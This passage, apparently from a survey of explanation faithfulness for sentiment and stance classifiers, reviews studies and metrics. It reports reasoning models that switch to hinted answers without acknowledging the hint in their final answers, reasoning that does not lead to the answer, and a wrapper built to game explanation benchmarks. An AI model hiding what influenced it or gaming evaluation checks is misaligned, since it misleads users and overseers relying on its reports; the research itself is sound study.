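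Reyes then used SHAP to estimate how much each word pushed SetFit towards "support" or "oppose", and added up these estimates for each kind of word. The table shows these totals and the rule-based model's weights on the same scale, with positive numbers favouring "support".

| Kind of word | Weight in the rule-based model | SHAP total for SetFit |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| Positive feeling | 1.27 | 0.93 |
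| Doubt | 0.21 | −0.17 |
| Certainty | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Emphasis | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Hedging | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Negative feeling | −1.24 | −0.83 |
| Con | −1.73 | −2.01 |

Reyes reports a statistical test that found no difference between the averages of the two columns, but it could not have found one, because rescaling had already set both averages to 0. The correlation between the columns, about 0.96 when calculated from the table, is more informative. Both models rely on the same four kinds of words, and each kind shifts their predictions in the same direction.

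But that comparison includes only words in the rule-based model's lists, which contain adjectives, adverbs and verbs. Reyes left out nouns because they often name the thing the speaker is for or against, and a classifier should not treat every mention of a country or policy as expressing the same stance. Reyes found that SetFit did use nouns in individual sentences. "Afghanistan" pushed one sentence towards "oppose" and "democracy" pushed it towards "support". In another, the phrase "aggression against" contributed strongly to "oppose".

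Reyes considers this reliance on topics a worrying bias, but not a conclusive finding. SHAP's scores are estimates, and the explainers that Agiollo and colleagues compared often disagreed about which words mattered. Comparing SHAP's scores with the rules does provide a short list of suspect words. "Afghanistan" stands out only because the rules give it no role. An experimenter could replace it with another country's name, leave the rest of the sentence unchanged and see whether SetFit's label changes.

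## When a language model states its reasons for a label, did it use them?

Reyes had to use SHAP to estimate why SetFit labelled a sentence "oppose", because SetFit cannot answer questions. When a prompted language model labels a sentence, a user can ask it why. Its answer is a self-explanation, meaning the reasons a language model states for its own output. The model generates this answer as it does any other text, one likely token at a time, and its training texts include many human explanations of why a review is negative. It can therefore give a good reason for a label whether or not that reason played any part in producing the label.

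### Stance systems that explain themselves

Lan, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a stance classifier called COLA, described in *Stance Detection with Collaborative Role-Infused LLM-Based Agents*, by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo a series of roles. The model first analyses a tweet as a linguist, as a specialist in the topic and as a heavy social media user. It then writes three separate arguments: that the tweet's author is in favour of the target, against it, or neutral. Finally, as a judge, it takes the tweet and the arguments and outputs a label with a short explanation.

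The arguments affect the label. When the researchers removed them, the F-score on tweets about the legalization of abortion fell from 71.0 to 39.2. But COLA also shows that the model can argue for any label on request, since at most one of the three arguments can support the correct label. The judge's explanation is even weaker evidence, because it comes after the label in the output and so can't have helped to produce it.

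Lan and colleagues discussed two of COLA's explanations and found them clear and reasonable, which is a judgement of plausibility. They also gave COLA's explanations to GPT-3.5 along with the tweets and asked it for the stance. On tweets about atheism, its F-score rose from 8.1 to 61.9, almost the same as COLA's own 62.3. However, the explanations can give the answer away. One of the two they discussed includes the conclusion that a tweet's insults and hashtags indicate a stance against Clinton, so GPT-3.5 could have copied the label. The experiment shows that the explanations contain useful information about the stance, but not that COLA's judge relied on the evidence cited in them.

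IRIS, a more recent system described in *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (Upadhyaya, Nejdl and Fisichella, 2025), uses its reasons to calculate the label. Llama 3.1 extracts snippets that might indicate a post's stance. From a post about nuclear power, it might take "I was against Nuclear power" and "nuclear should be in the mix". Llama also describes the post's tone, for example how much empathy it shows. A ranking model selects the most relevant snippets, and a classifier predicts a stance from each one together with the description of tone. IRIS then gives the post the stance predicted for the majority of these snippets.

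The snippets are therefore inputs to the classifier, which makes them better candidates for its reasons than COLA's explanations. On VAST, a collection of comments on many topics, a version without the descriptions of tone had an F-score of 83.06, against 85.56 for the full system. So the snippets can support most of the system's accuracy without the descriptions. This doesn't show how much the full system uses a particular snippet, because every prediction also draws on the description of the whole post.

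The researchers compared the snippets with words that people had marked in 100 posts and found a good match (an F-score of 0.859 out of 1). They also asked three master's students to rate the explanations for "faithfulness", which the researchers defined as alignment with the model's true reasoning. The snippets scored 4.36 out of 5, and the descriptions of tone scored 4.25. But people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, so both evaluations measure plausibility. The researchers did not delete a snippet and run the classifier again, which would have tested whether the classifier used it.

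### Asking the model to classify its own edits

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used self-consistency checks to test whether a model's behaviour agrees with its explanations. For a film review, the check takes three separate conversations. In the first, the model labels the review positive, negative, neutral or unknown. In the second, it explains the sentiment by listing words or changing the text. In the third, it classifies the changed review. The conversations have to be separate because otherwise the request for a positive version would still be in the model's context, and that alone might lead it to label the edited review positive.

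The researchers tested two sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Falcon and one of Mistral on IMDB reviews. The table shows the three kinds of explanation and which models did best.

| Explanation | What the model does | Label needed to pass | Best on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Rewrites the review to reverse its sentiment, with as few edits as possible | The opposite label | Llama 2 |
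| Decisive words | Lists the words without which nobody could tell the sentiment, and a program blanks them out | Unknown | Mistral 7B, by a wide margin |
| Redaction | Blanks out those words itself | Unknown | Falcon 40B |

Mistral's counterfactuals also passed consistently, while Falcon's did badly. The larger Llama 2 wrote good counterfactuals for film reviews but failed to name the reviews' decisive words, although it could name them in two other tasks. Passing one kind of check therefore gave users little reason to trust a model's other explanations. All these models date from 2023, so the rankings are of historical interest, but anyone can run the same checks on newer models.

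An explanation can pass as faithful without showing which parts of a text mattered to the label. One review complained that a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly was "awful", seemed to be set in America and gave Kelly an Irish accent. Asked to make it positive with as few edits as possible, the larger Llama 2 wrote an almost entirely new review that called the film a "must-see" and excused the accent as artistic licence. It then labelled the new review positive, so the explanation counted as faithful. But with so many changes, a reader can't tell which of the original complaints had mattered. A differently worded request led to a smaller edit that also passed. It changed "awful" to "fantastic" and "worst" to "best", but it also swapped Australia and America.

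The check on decisive words can also reject a correct explanation. For the toy classifier and the review "superb and fun", an explanation that named only "superb" would fail, because "fun" keeps the label positive without it. The check tests whether the named words are necessary for the label, whereas the proofs of sufficiency tested whether they were enough.

The blanks themselves may influence the result. In one example from a different task, Llama 2 gave the number of blank spaces as one of its reasons for answering "unknown". Blanking out the same number of other words would show how often a model answers "unknown" merely because something is missing.

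Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could earn a pass without knowing anything about itself, by imitating people well both when it classifies a text and when it edits one. This is especially plausible for sentiment, since almost anyone could turn a negative review into one that the model would call positive. The researchers also varied the wording, asking what "you" would consider the sentiment to be or what "a human" would. This made little difference, though one might expect it to matter if the model were using special knowledge of its own workings. An explanation based on general knowledge can still be useful, and a 2026 experiment found that self-explanations help predict models' behaviour.

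Finally, the researchers ran the checks only on reviews that the model had labelled correctly, to avoid crediting models for edits that changed nothing. The results therefore don't cover explanations of mistakes, which are often the ones a user most needs.

### Turning a stated reason into a formula

An explanation that lists words is easy to test by blanking out those words in the text, but people usually want a reason such as "the reviewer disliked the food". The more thorough tests of such free-text reasons come from other tasks, so they show what can go wrong with a stated reason but not how often it happens in sentiment or stance classification.

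Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, turned free-text reasons into logic. Their task was natural language inference, as in Boufouss and colleagues' experiments, with a premise and a hypothesis as the two texts. Suppose the premise describes a cat asleep on a sofa, and the hypothesis is "A dog is asleep on a sofa". The classifier answers "contradiction", and the explanation is "A cat is not a dog". The method has three steps:

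1. Extract the two terms and the relation between them, here dog, cat and "is not".
2. Replace one term with the other in the hypothesis, which gives "A cat is asleep on a sofa".
3. Work out what the label should now be if the reason was right, and check whether the classifier gives it.

If the difference between cats and dogs was the whole reason for the contradiction, the premise should imply the new hypothesis. A classifier that still answers "contradiction" must have had some other reason. The expected label depends on the original one:

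| Original label | Form of the reason | Expected label after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Implied | A is the same as B | Implied |
| Contradiction | A is not B | Implied |
| Neither | A does not imply B | Implied for one replacement, neither for the other |

The explanation's score is 1 minus the distance between the classifier's answer and the expected answer. In the simplest version, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't.

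For contradictions, Sia and colleagues must also assume that the stated reason is sufficient for the label, which logic alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose the hypothesis had been "A dog is chasing a ball". "A cat is not a dog" is still a true reason for the contradiction, but replacing "dog" with "cat" gives "A cat is chasing a ball", which also contradicts a premise about a sleeping cat. A good classifier would answer "contradiction" again, and the explanation would fail the test. A failure may therefore mean that the model didn't use the reason, or only that the reason was incomplete.

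A separate small language model wrote the explanations in their experiments, but the method would work equally well on self-explanations. When the explaining model received all the relevant information, its explanations scored 0.126 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1. When it received only the label, they scored −0.245. Scores in this version can be negative because the distance has no upper limit. The method therefore penalized explanations written without the input, as it should, but even the informed ones scored low.

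Sia and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate cases where the classifier agreed with people from cases where it didn't. The method did better than two earlier ones, but only after the researchers removed examples where people themselves didn't give the expected label. Without this filter, the results were negative. They mostly blame poor explanations by the human annotators, but a user checking a real classifier would run into poor explanations too.

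In an invented example that Sia and colleagues did not test, a language model reads "The soup was cold. The waiter was lovely." It labels the review negative and explains, "because the food was bad". This explanation denies the proposition "the food was good", and one way to write it as a formula is "positive if and only if the food was good". An experimenter then writes reviews with the other three combinations of good or bad food and service and asks the model to label them.

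| Review | Food good | Service good | Model's label | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold. The waiter was lovely. | no | yes | negative | true |
| The soup was hot. The waiter was lovely. | yes | yes | positive | true |
| The soup was cold. The waiter was rude. | no | no | negative | true |
| The soup was hot. The waiter was rude. | yes | no | negative | false |

The second review supports the explanation, because improving the food changed the label. But the formula fails on the last review, where the food is good and the label is still negative. "Positive if and only if the food and the service were both good" fits all four reviews.

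Calling the model's explanation false would be harsh, since it may mean only that bad food is enough for a negative label. The formula "if the food was bad, then negative" is true in every row. The word "because" doesn't specify which formula the explanation implies, so whoever extracts the logic partly decides how hard the test will be.

Passing would not prove that the model used the proposition either, because it might be reacting to the word "cold". Testing it on a review that says "I could have chilled my beer in the soup", which doesn't use the word, would help to find out. If that review's label also depended on the remark about the soup, it would be more plausible that the model had represented the food as bad.

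### Looking for the stated concepts inside the model

A more direct test is to look for the stated reason in the model's internal states. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, do this for free-text self-explanations. For classification, their method works as follows:

1. The model labels a text and explains the label.
2. A second language model picks out the concepts that the explanation mentions, choosing from a fixed list.
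3. For each concept, the researchers find a direction in the first model's activations by comparing the averages for texts with and without it, much as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment.
4. They subtract this direction from the activations while the model processes the text, in increasing amounts, and record the probability of the original label.
5. The explanation's faithfulness is the share of its concepts that affect this probability.

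Step 4 fits a straight line, p = β₀ + β₁λ, where p is the probability of the label and λ runs from 0 (nothing removed) to 1 (the whole direction removed). If removing the concept "bad food" lowered the probability of "negative" steadily from 0.9 to 0.6, the slope β₁ would be −0.3. The published formula counts a concept when this slope is above 0, which is presumably a mistake, since removing a concept that supports a label should make the label less likely. Slopes that aren't statistically significant count as 0. An explanation that cited three concepts, two of which had an effect, would score 2/3.

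Bhan and colleagues tested four models on sorting news articles by topic and classifying legal texts. The table shows the average faithfulness of the explanations, separately for correct and incorrect labels.

| Model | News, correct | News, incorrect | Legal, correct | Legal, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
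| Gemma 2, 27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

Explanations of correct labels usually scored higher than explanations of incorrect ones, with two exceptions. The largest model never scored best. Some unfaithful explanations confused related topics, citing business concepts for an article the model had labelled world news.

A score of 96% doesn't mean that an explanation was 96% complete or accurate. A concept counts fully if its effect is statistically significant, even if the effect is tiny. Removing concepts that the explanation never mentioned might also have changed the probability, and if most of those concepts had such an effect, a high score would be easy to get. For sentiment, the overlap that Khan and colleagues found would be a further problem, since removing "joy" could affect the label even if the model had not used joy specifically.

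The same method can check an intermediate step. A model asked which country the director of the film *Persona* came from may answer "Sweden" and explain that the director was Ingmar Bergman. Bhan and colleagues used a technique that translates a model's internal states into words to look for the person named in the explanation. Among correct answers to such questions, they found the name in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. In the other cases, the model may have linked the film directly to the country and added the director afterwards, or the technique may have missed a name that was there. A sentiment classifier could similarly label "I left half my plate" as negative without first inferring that the writer disliked the food, and give that reason only when asked.

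### Influences that the explanation leaves out

NeuroFaith checks whether the concepts in an explanation affect the label, but an explanation can cite only real influences and still omit the main one. Suppose someone adds "Our senior analyst thinks this review is positive" to a prompt. The model changes its label to positive and explains that the reviewer praised the room. The praise may well have contributed, but an explanation that leaves out the analyst is seriously misleading.

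Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured such omissions in 12 reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, not sentiment or stance. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young treated the hint as having influenced it and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged that influence.

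Two automatic methods judged the reasoning. In the stricter one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to three other language models.

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three models |
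|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The rate at which models acknowledge a hint varies by model and by study. In Young's study, Claude judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters explained very little of the difference between models. An earlier study with less explicit hints found much lower rates, including 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 74.8% for the same model in Young's study.

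The two judges disagreed most about the role of the professor's opinion. Almost every model's reasoning mentioned it, but according to Claude only about half of the reasoning relied on it for the answer. A model can easily note that an expert favours an answer and then argue for it independently. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other, although Young considers the ranking of the models stable across the two.

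The acknowledgement rate for the "earlier conversation" hint may be low partly because some answers changed for unrelated reasons. Young also tried a wordless cue, reordering the options so that the wrong answer came first, and 186 answers changed to match. Some of those changes probably happened by chance. If 186 of the 650 changes after the "earlier conversation" hint were also unrelated to it, the models would have acknowledged the hint in about half of the remaining cases.

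In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, though a final answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to mention much. Either way, a company that showed users only the final answer and its short justification would usually hide the hint's influence from them.

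### Whether the reasoning leads to the answer

A reasoning model writes its reasons before its answer, so unlike the explanation from COLA's judge, those reasons could affect the answer. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests whether they do by planting false reasoning. The paper uses "stance" to mean the position that a piece of reasoning takes, such as "option B is correct" or "the claim is false", not an author's attitude to a target. None of its seven tasks is sentiment or stance classification.

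In each test, a model first answers a question normally. The researchers then start it again with a flawed argument for a different answer already in place, as though the model had begun to reason that way itself. They count the model as faithful on that question if it meets two conditions:

- In both runs, each part of the output takes the same position as the part before it or explicitly explains why it departs from it.
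- The planted argument changes the position of the model's later reasoning, its final answer or both.

A sentiment version might use the review "Lovely room, kind staff, and I left half my plate". If a model had labelled it negative, the planted reasoning could argue that leaving half a plate shows how generous the portions were. If the model accepted this and answered "positive", it would count as faithful, though wrong. It would count as unfaithful if it accepted the argument but still answered "negative" without comment, because its answer didn't follow from its reasoning.

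Across 12 models and 7,186 questions, Han and colleagues found unfaithfulness in 49.7% of the outputs they could evaluate. Qwen3-32B was the most faithful at 73.3%, and Magistral-Small was the least at 26.1%. Faithfulness was lowest on programming (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest on legal decisions (70.2%). It averaged 58.0% on deciding whether a research paper was acceptable, the task most like judging an opinion. But that average excludes more than half of the papers, mostly because the planted argument had to oppose the model's original position and often didn't.

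The 49.7% can't be read as a rate of rationalisation, because a model can fail by doing what a user would want. Under the definition, a model that spots the planted error, explains it and returns to its original answer meets the first condition but fails the second, because neither its position nor its answer has changed. Most failures involved the first condition, and some of these are more worrying. In the Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, the break often came late, between the model's own new reasoning and its final answer. In the GPT-OSS family, it often came at the start, when the model dropped the planted argument without explaining why. That may only show that the model didn't treat the argument as its own.

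Han and colleagues compared versions of two models before and after reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers in the right format. Faithfulness fell from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that such rewards let a model reach the right answer with reasoning that doesn't support it. But the drop is ambiguous in the same way, because training for correct answers could also make a model better at recovering from a planted mistake, which this test can count as unfaithful.

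## How far can tests of faithfulness be trusted?

RFEval can score a reasoning model as unfaithful for recovering from a planted mistake. Tests that remove words from a text and measure how the classifier's output changes have similar problems. Any score, good or bad, may reflect the quality of the explanation or a flaw in the test.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two scores that later studies most often use. Both compare the probability p that the classifier gives its own label before and after a change to the text:

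comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the named words)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(named words only)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the named words are removed. A high score is good because the drop should be large if those words mattered. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, so a low score is good, since the probability should fall very little if they were enough.

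The toy classifier produces a sum, which the logistic function turns into a probability of "positive": p = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)). For the review "thin but superb and fun", the sum is 3 and the probability is 0.953.

| Named words | Sum without them | Comprehensiveness | Sum with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 0.953 − 0.500 = 0.453 | 3 | 0.953 − 0.953 = 0 |
| fun | 1 | 0.953 − 0.731 = 0.222 | 2 | 0.953 − 0.881 = 0.072 |
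| superb, fun | −2 | 0.953 − 0.119 = 0.833 | 5 | 0.953 − 0.993 = −0.041 |

"Superb" scores better than "fun" on both measures, as it should. An explanation that names both words scores better still, even though "superb" alone is enough for the label. Comparisons are therefore fair only between explanations of similar length. For explainers that rank every word, DeYoung and colleagues address this by averaging each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also report the scores for a random ranking.

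The scores depend on the rest of the review too. In "superb and fun", deleting "superb" lowers the probability only from 0.993 to 0.881, a comprehensiveness of 0.113, although the word's weight is 3 in both reviews. Sufficiency in this sense is also much weaker than proved sufficiency, because it covers only one variant of the text instead of all the permitted ones.

### Texts that nobody would write

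Deleting "superb" from the toy review leaves "thin but and fun". The toy classifier still works on this text because it only checks for three words, but a neural network was probably never trained on anything like it. Researchers call such inputs off-distribution.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that if a particular trained network's confidence falls after someone replaces words in its input, the replacement is clearly the cause. They are therefore unconvinced by the common complaint that nobody can tell whether the confidence fell because the network lost information or because the text was strange.

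Their own objection is that a network's output on texts unlike its training data depends largely on things other than what it learned from that data. Suppose developers train BERT to label single words from a sentiment dictionary, and an explainer then measures a word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask token. Every comparison uses the network's output for a lone mask, which never appeared in the training data. That output depends largely on the random numbers that training started from and on settings that the developers chose for other reasons. Part of the explanation would therefore reflect the random seed rather than what the network learned from its data, which is what people expect an explanation to tell them.

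The method of removing words also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen words in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. With BERT on film-review sentences, replacing word vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token.

### Better scores for the same explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, deliberately exploited the difference between whole reviews and fragments. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.) They put a wrapper around a sentiment classifier, which works as follows:

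1. A second network detects whether the input is a normal review, the named words alone, or a review with the named words removed.
2. For a normal review, the wrapper returns the original classifier's output.
3. For the named words alone, it returns a probability of 1 for the label they explain.
4. For a review without them, it returns a probability of 0 for that label.

The labels and explanations of ordinary reviews stay the same, but the scores improve greatly. The table shows results on film reviews, with sufficiency defined as in ERASER, where lower is better. The explainer integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank text to the real one.

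| Explainer | Comprehensiveness, before | After | Sufficiency, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

With the wrapper, random words get a much higher comprehensiveness score than LIME gets without it. (The row for random words is identical to the one that Hsia and colleagues give for a question-answering dataset, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

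The same trick works on the toy classifier. A programmer could add a rule that gives any text containing "but and" a probability of 0 of being positive. No ordinary review would trigger the rule, but it would raise the comprehensiveness of "superb" from 0.453 to 0.953.

Few developers would install such a wrapper, so the experiment is little evidence of how often published scores are inflated. But it shows that the scores depend on behaviour that never appears in ordinary use of the classifier, and this behaviour can also change by accident. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag trained a legal classifier with a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping (*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, 2026). The penalty didn't make the classifier fairer or change its performance, but the sufficiency of SHAP's explanations got worse in all five training runs.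 A control penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. The classifier may have begun to spread its reliance over more words, or only to treat fragments differently, and the sufficiency score can't distinguish the two.

### Teaching the classifier to accept gaps

If unfamiliar texts are the problem, developers can train classifiers on them. Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on each text twice, once whole and once with most of its words hidden at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points when words were missing. After this training, the type of blank the researchers used hardly mattered.

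The explanation scores changed a great deal, and sometimes the ranking of the explainers did too. On SNLI, a dataset of image captions for natural language inference, anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME with ordinary BERT models (11.9 against 20.0 percentage points, where lower is better). With the retrained models, LIME had the better score (27.1 against 31.0). Most scores also got worse, which Hase and colleagues attribute to how easily strange fragments push an ordinary network's confidence to 0 or 1.

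In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) hide anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch and leave the other half intact. Over 16 datasets, this did not reduce the accuracy of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on complete texts. They also test statistically whether the network's internal states on masked texts resemble those on similarly masked validation texts. This test can show that a text is off-distribution, but it cannot prove that a text is in-distribution.

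Madsen and colleagues mask the most important words step by step, recalculating the importance of the rest each time, and compare the fall in performance with the fall under random masking. On film-review sentences, ranking words by the effect of masking each one scored 51.6, where 0 means no better than random. Integrated gradients scored 31.8 in its best version, and one simpler gradient method scored −3.7. The highest-scoring methods also use masking, which gives them an advantage in this test.

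This kind of training also makes a mask stand for an unknown word rather than a missing one. The network learns to predict the whole review's label from the words that remain. For "thin but [blank] and fun", it can allow for the chance that the hidden word was "superb".

However, the repair works only for people who can train the classifier. An auditor who retrains a company's model would be testing a different model. Madsen and colleagues' method also relies on models that learned to fill in masks during their original training, so it doesn't directly apply to prompted models that write text one token at a time. And a developer who wanted high scores could still put a wrapper like Hsia and colleagues' around a model trained this way.

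### Training a new classifier for the test

An older fix removes the named words from every text in the dataset and trains a new classifier on the rest. Wagner and Foster (2023), in *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, did this with restaurant and laptop reviews, where the classifier must judge one aspect at a time, such as the service. The table shows the accuracy of new BERT classifiers that received only the selected words, the aspect and the length of the sentence.

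| Words available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 84.6% |
| None | 69.3% |
| A random quarter | 72.2% |
| The quarter ranked highest by a gradient method | 79.3% |
| The quarter ranked highest by LIME | 82.6% |
| Words that people marked as expressing the sentiment | 90.1% |

A new classifier given only the quarter of each sentence that LIME selected did nearly as well as one given the whole sentence. Without that quarter, it did no better than a classifier that saw no words. Wagner and Foster conclude that LIME's explanations are faithful, and more so than the gradient method's.

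But in the last row, the words that people marked scored best, although the annotators had chosen them without looking at any classifier. The test can't establish faithfulness because it measures how much the selected words help a new classifier find the correct label, not how much the original classifier used them. Wagner and Foster take the result as a sign that the original classifier wasn't making full use of the marked words. Madsen and colleagues add that the selection can leak the label, since an explainer picks its words after the original classifier has made a prediction.

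### A test that deletes nothing

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) avoids deletion by joining sentences with opposite labels into one text, called a mosaic. When an explainer justifies the label "negative", its evidence for the label should lie in the negative sentences and its evidence against it in the others. The score is the share of the evidence that falls in the correct sentences, adjusted for sentence length. Across three classification tasks, two of them on film reviews, integrated gradients did best overall when the computation each method needed was also considered.

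The mosaic still isn't a text that anyone would write. A more serious problem is that a perfectly accurate explanation can score below 1. Suppose the toy classifier receives a mosaic of the positive sentence "thin but superb and fun" and the negative sentence "a thin plot", and the explainer reports the classifier's true weights. In the positive sentence, "superb" and "fun" contribute 5/5 = 1 of correct evidence, and "thin" contributes 2/5 = 0.4 of evidence that the metric counts as misplaced. The negative sentence contributes 2/3 of correct evidence. The score is (1 + 0.67) / (1 + 0.67 + 0.4), or about 0.81. An explainer that left out the effect of "thin" in the positive sentence would score 1.

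### When the scores contradict each other

As Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, the field has no consistent formal definition of faithfulness, so each score in effect uses its own. For example, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four methods' explanations of how a film-review classifier labelled the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation was the worst of the four by sufficiency, but the best by the share of words one must delete before the label flips. The reverse was true of the explanation made by removing one word at a time.

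To find out which scores to trust, Chan and colleagues paired each real explanation with random numbers and counted how often each score was better for the real one. The table gives the results for BERT, with 8,000 pairs per dataset.

| Score | Film-review sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label flip when the top word goes? | 14.8% | 6.1% |
| Share of words to delete before the label flips | 65.2% | 72.0% |
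| Sufficiency | 71.0% | 79.3% |
| Comprehensiveness | 75.4% | 80.4% |
| Correlation of importance with probability as words disappear | 65.5% | 68.1% |
| Correlation of importance with probability as words appear | 75.9% | 75.8% |

The first score does badly because deleting one word rarely flips a label, so most pairs are tied. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take less computation because they need about five runs of the classifier per text, whereas the correlations need one per word, or 193 on average for an IMDB review.

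Still, on single sentences, comprehensiveness scored the real explanation no higher than random numbers about a quarter of the time. Some of these failures may be due to the explainers, since the method assumes that a real explanation is almost always more faithful than random numbers. That assumption can't hold for all seven explainers in Agiollo and colleagues' experiments, because they hardly agreed with one another.

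Tests of free-text explanations are no more consistent. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) compares two yes-or-no tests of whether a language model's explanation is faithful. It reports that on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the two tests disagreed on 48% of explanations, averaged over four models, while two coin tosses would disagree 50% of the time. The rate ranged from 36% for Mistral 7B to 54% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

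Some disagreement between scores is legitimate, because some measure whether the named words were enough for the label and others measure whether they were necessary. Averaging the two kinds of score would hide this difference.

### Faithfulness and plausibility in sentiment studies

DeYoung and colleagues scored explainers of a film-review classifier for faithfulness and measured how well the explainers' rankings matched the words people marked.

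| Explainer | Match with human-marked words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matched people best, but LIME had the best scores for faithfulness while matching people hardly better than a random ranking did.

El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, found a similar split. They explained eight sentiment classifiers with LIME, SHAP and anchors, then gave each classifier only the words in the explanation. BERT labelled 92.6% of the sentences correctly with LIME's words, 87.6% with SHAP's and 67.3% with the anchors. But the anchors agreed best with the words that ten data scientists had marked.

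That doesn't make anchors unfaithful. An anchor should preserve the label when other words replace the rest of the text, but El Zini and colleagues removed the rest instead. In Bassan, Eliav and Gur's tests, anchors kept the label far more often under random replacement than under masking.

Their measure also scores explanations against the correct labels instead of the classifier's own, so it penalizes a faithful explanation of a mistake. The comparison with people is also unreliable, because 934 of the 1,973 sentences had no word that all of their annotators marked.

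The two studies do not show that plausible explanations tend to be unfaithful. Wagner and Foster found moderate agreement between the words LIME selected and those people had marked, and much of the mismatch had innocent causes. For example, LIME's selections had a fixed length, and they often included the name of the aspect, which the classifier needs to find the relevant opinion. When Wagner and Foster let the length vary to fit the human selection, agreement rose from about 60% to over 80%.

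### Scrambling the weights

An explanation of a classifier should depend on the classifier. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and running the explainer again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't be describing anything the network learned.

Suppose someone shuffles the toy classifier's weights so that "thin" adds 3, "fun" adds 2 and "superb" subtracts 2. The review "thin but superb and fun" still has a sum of 3 and a positive label, but "thin" is now the word that guarantees the label. An explainer that uses a dictionary to pick the review's most flattering word would still name "superb" and fail the check, showing that its explanation of the original classifier was correct only by luck.

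Passing a faithfulness test proves much less than failing one. An explainer that used the network's weights to seed a random choice of words would produce different output whenever the weights changed, but it would explain nothing.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) cites the check in criticizing a much newer kind of explanation. A natural language autoencoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced earlier that year, describes a model's internal activations in English. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few phrases, and another turns the phrases back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

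Šekrst and Geld argue that this test shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, not that the description is true. They imagine a description that lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then adds that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The second copy may be able to pick out the activation from the list alone. If so, replacing the second half with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might hardly change the score.

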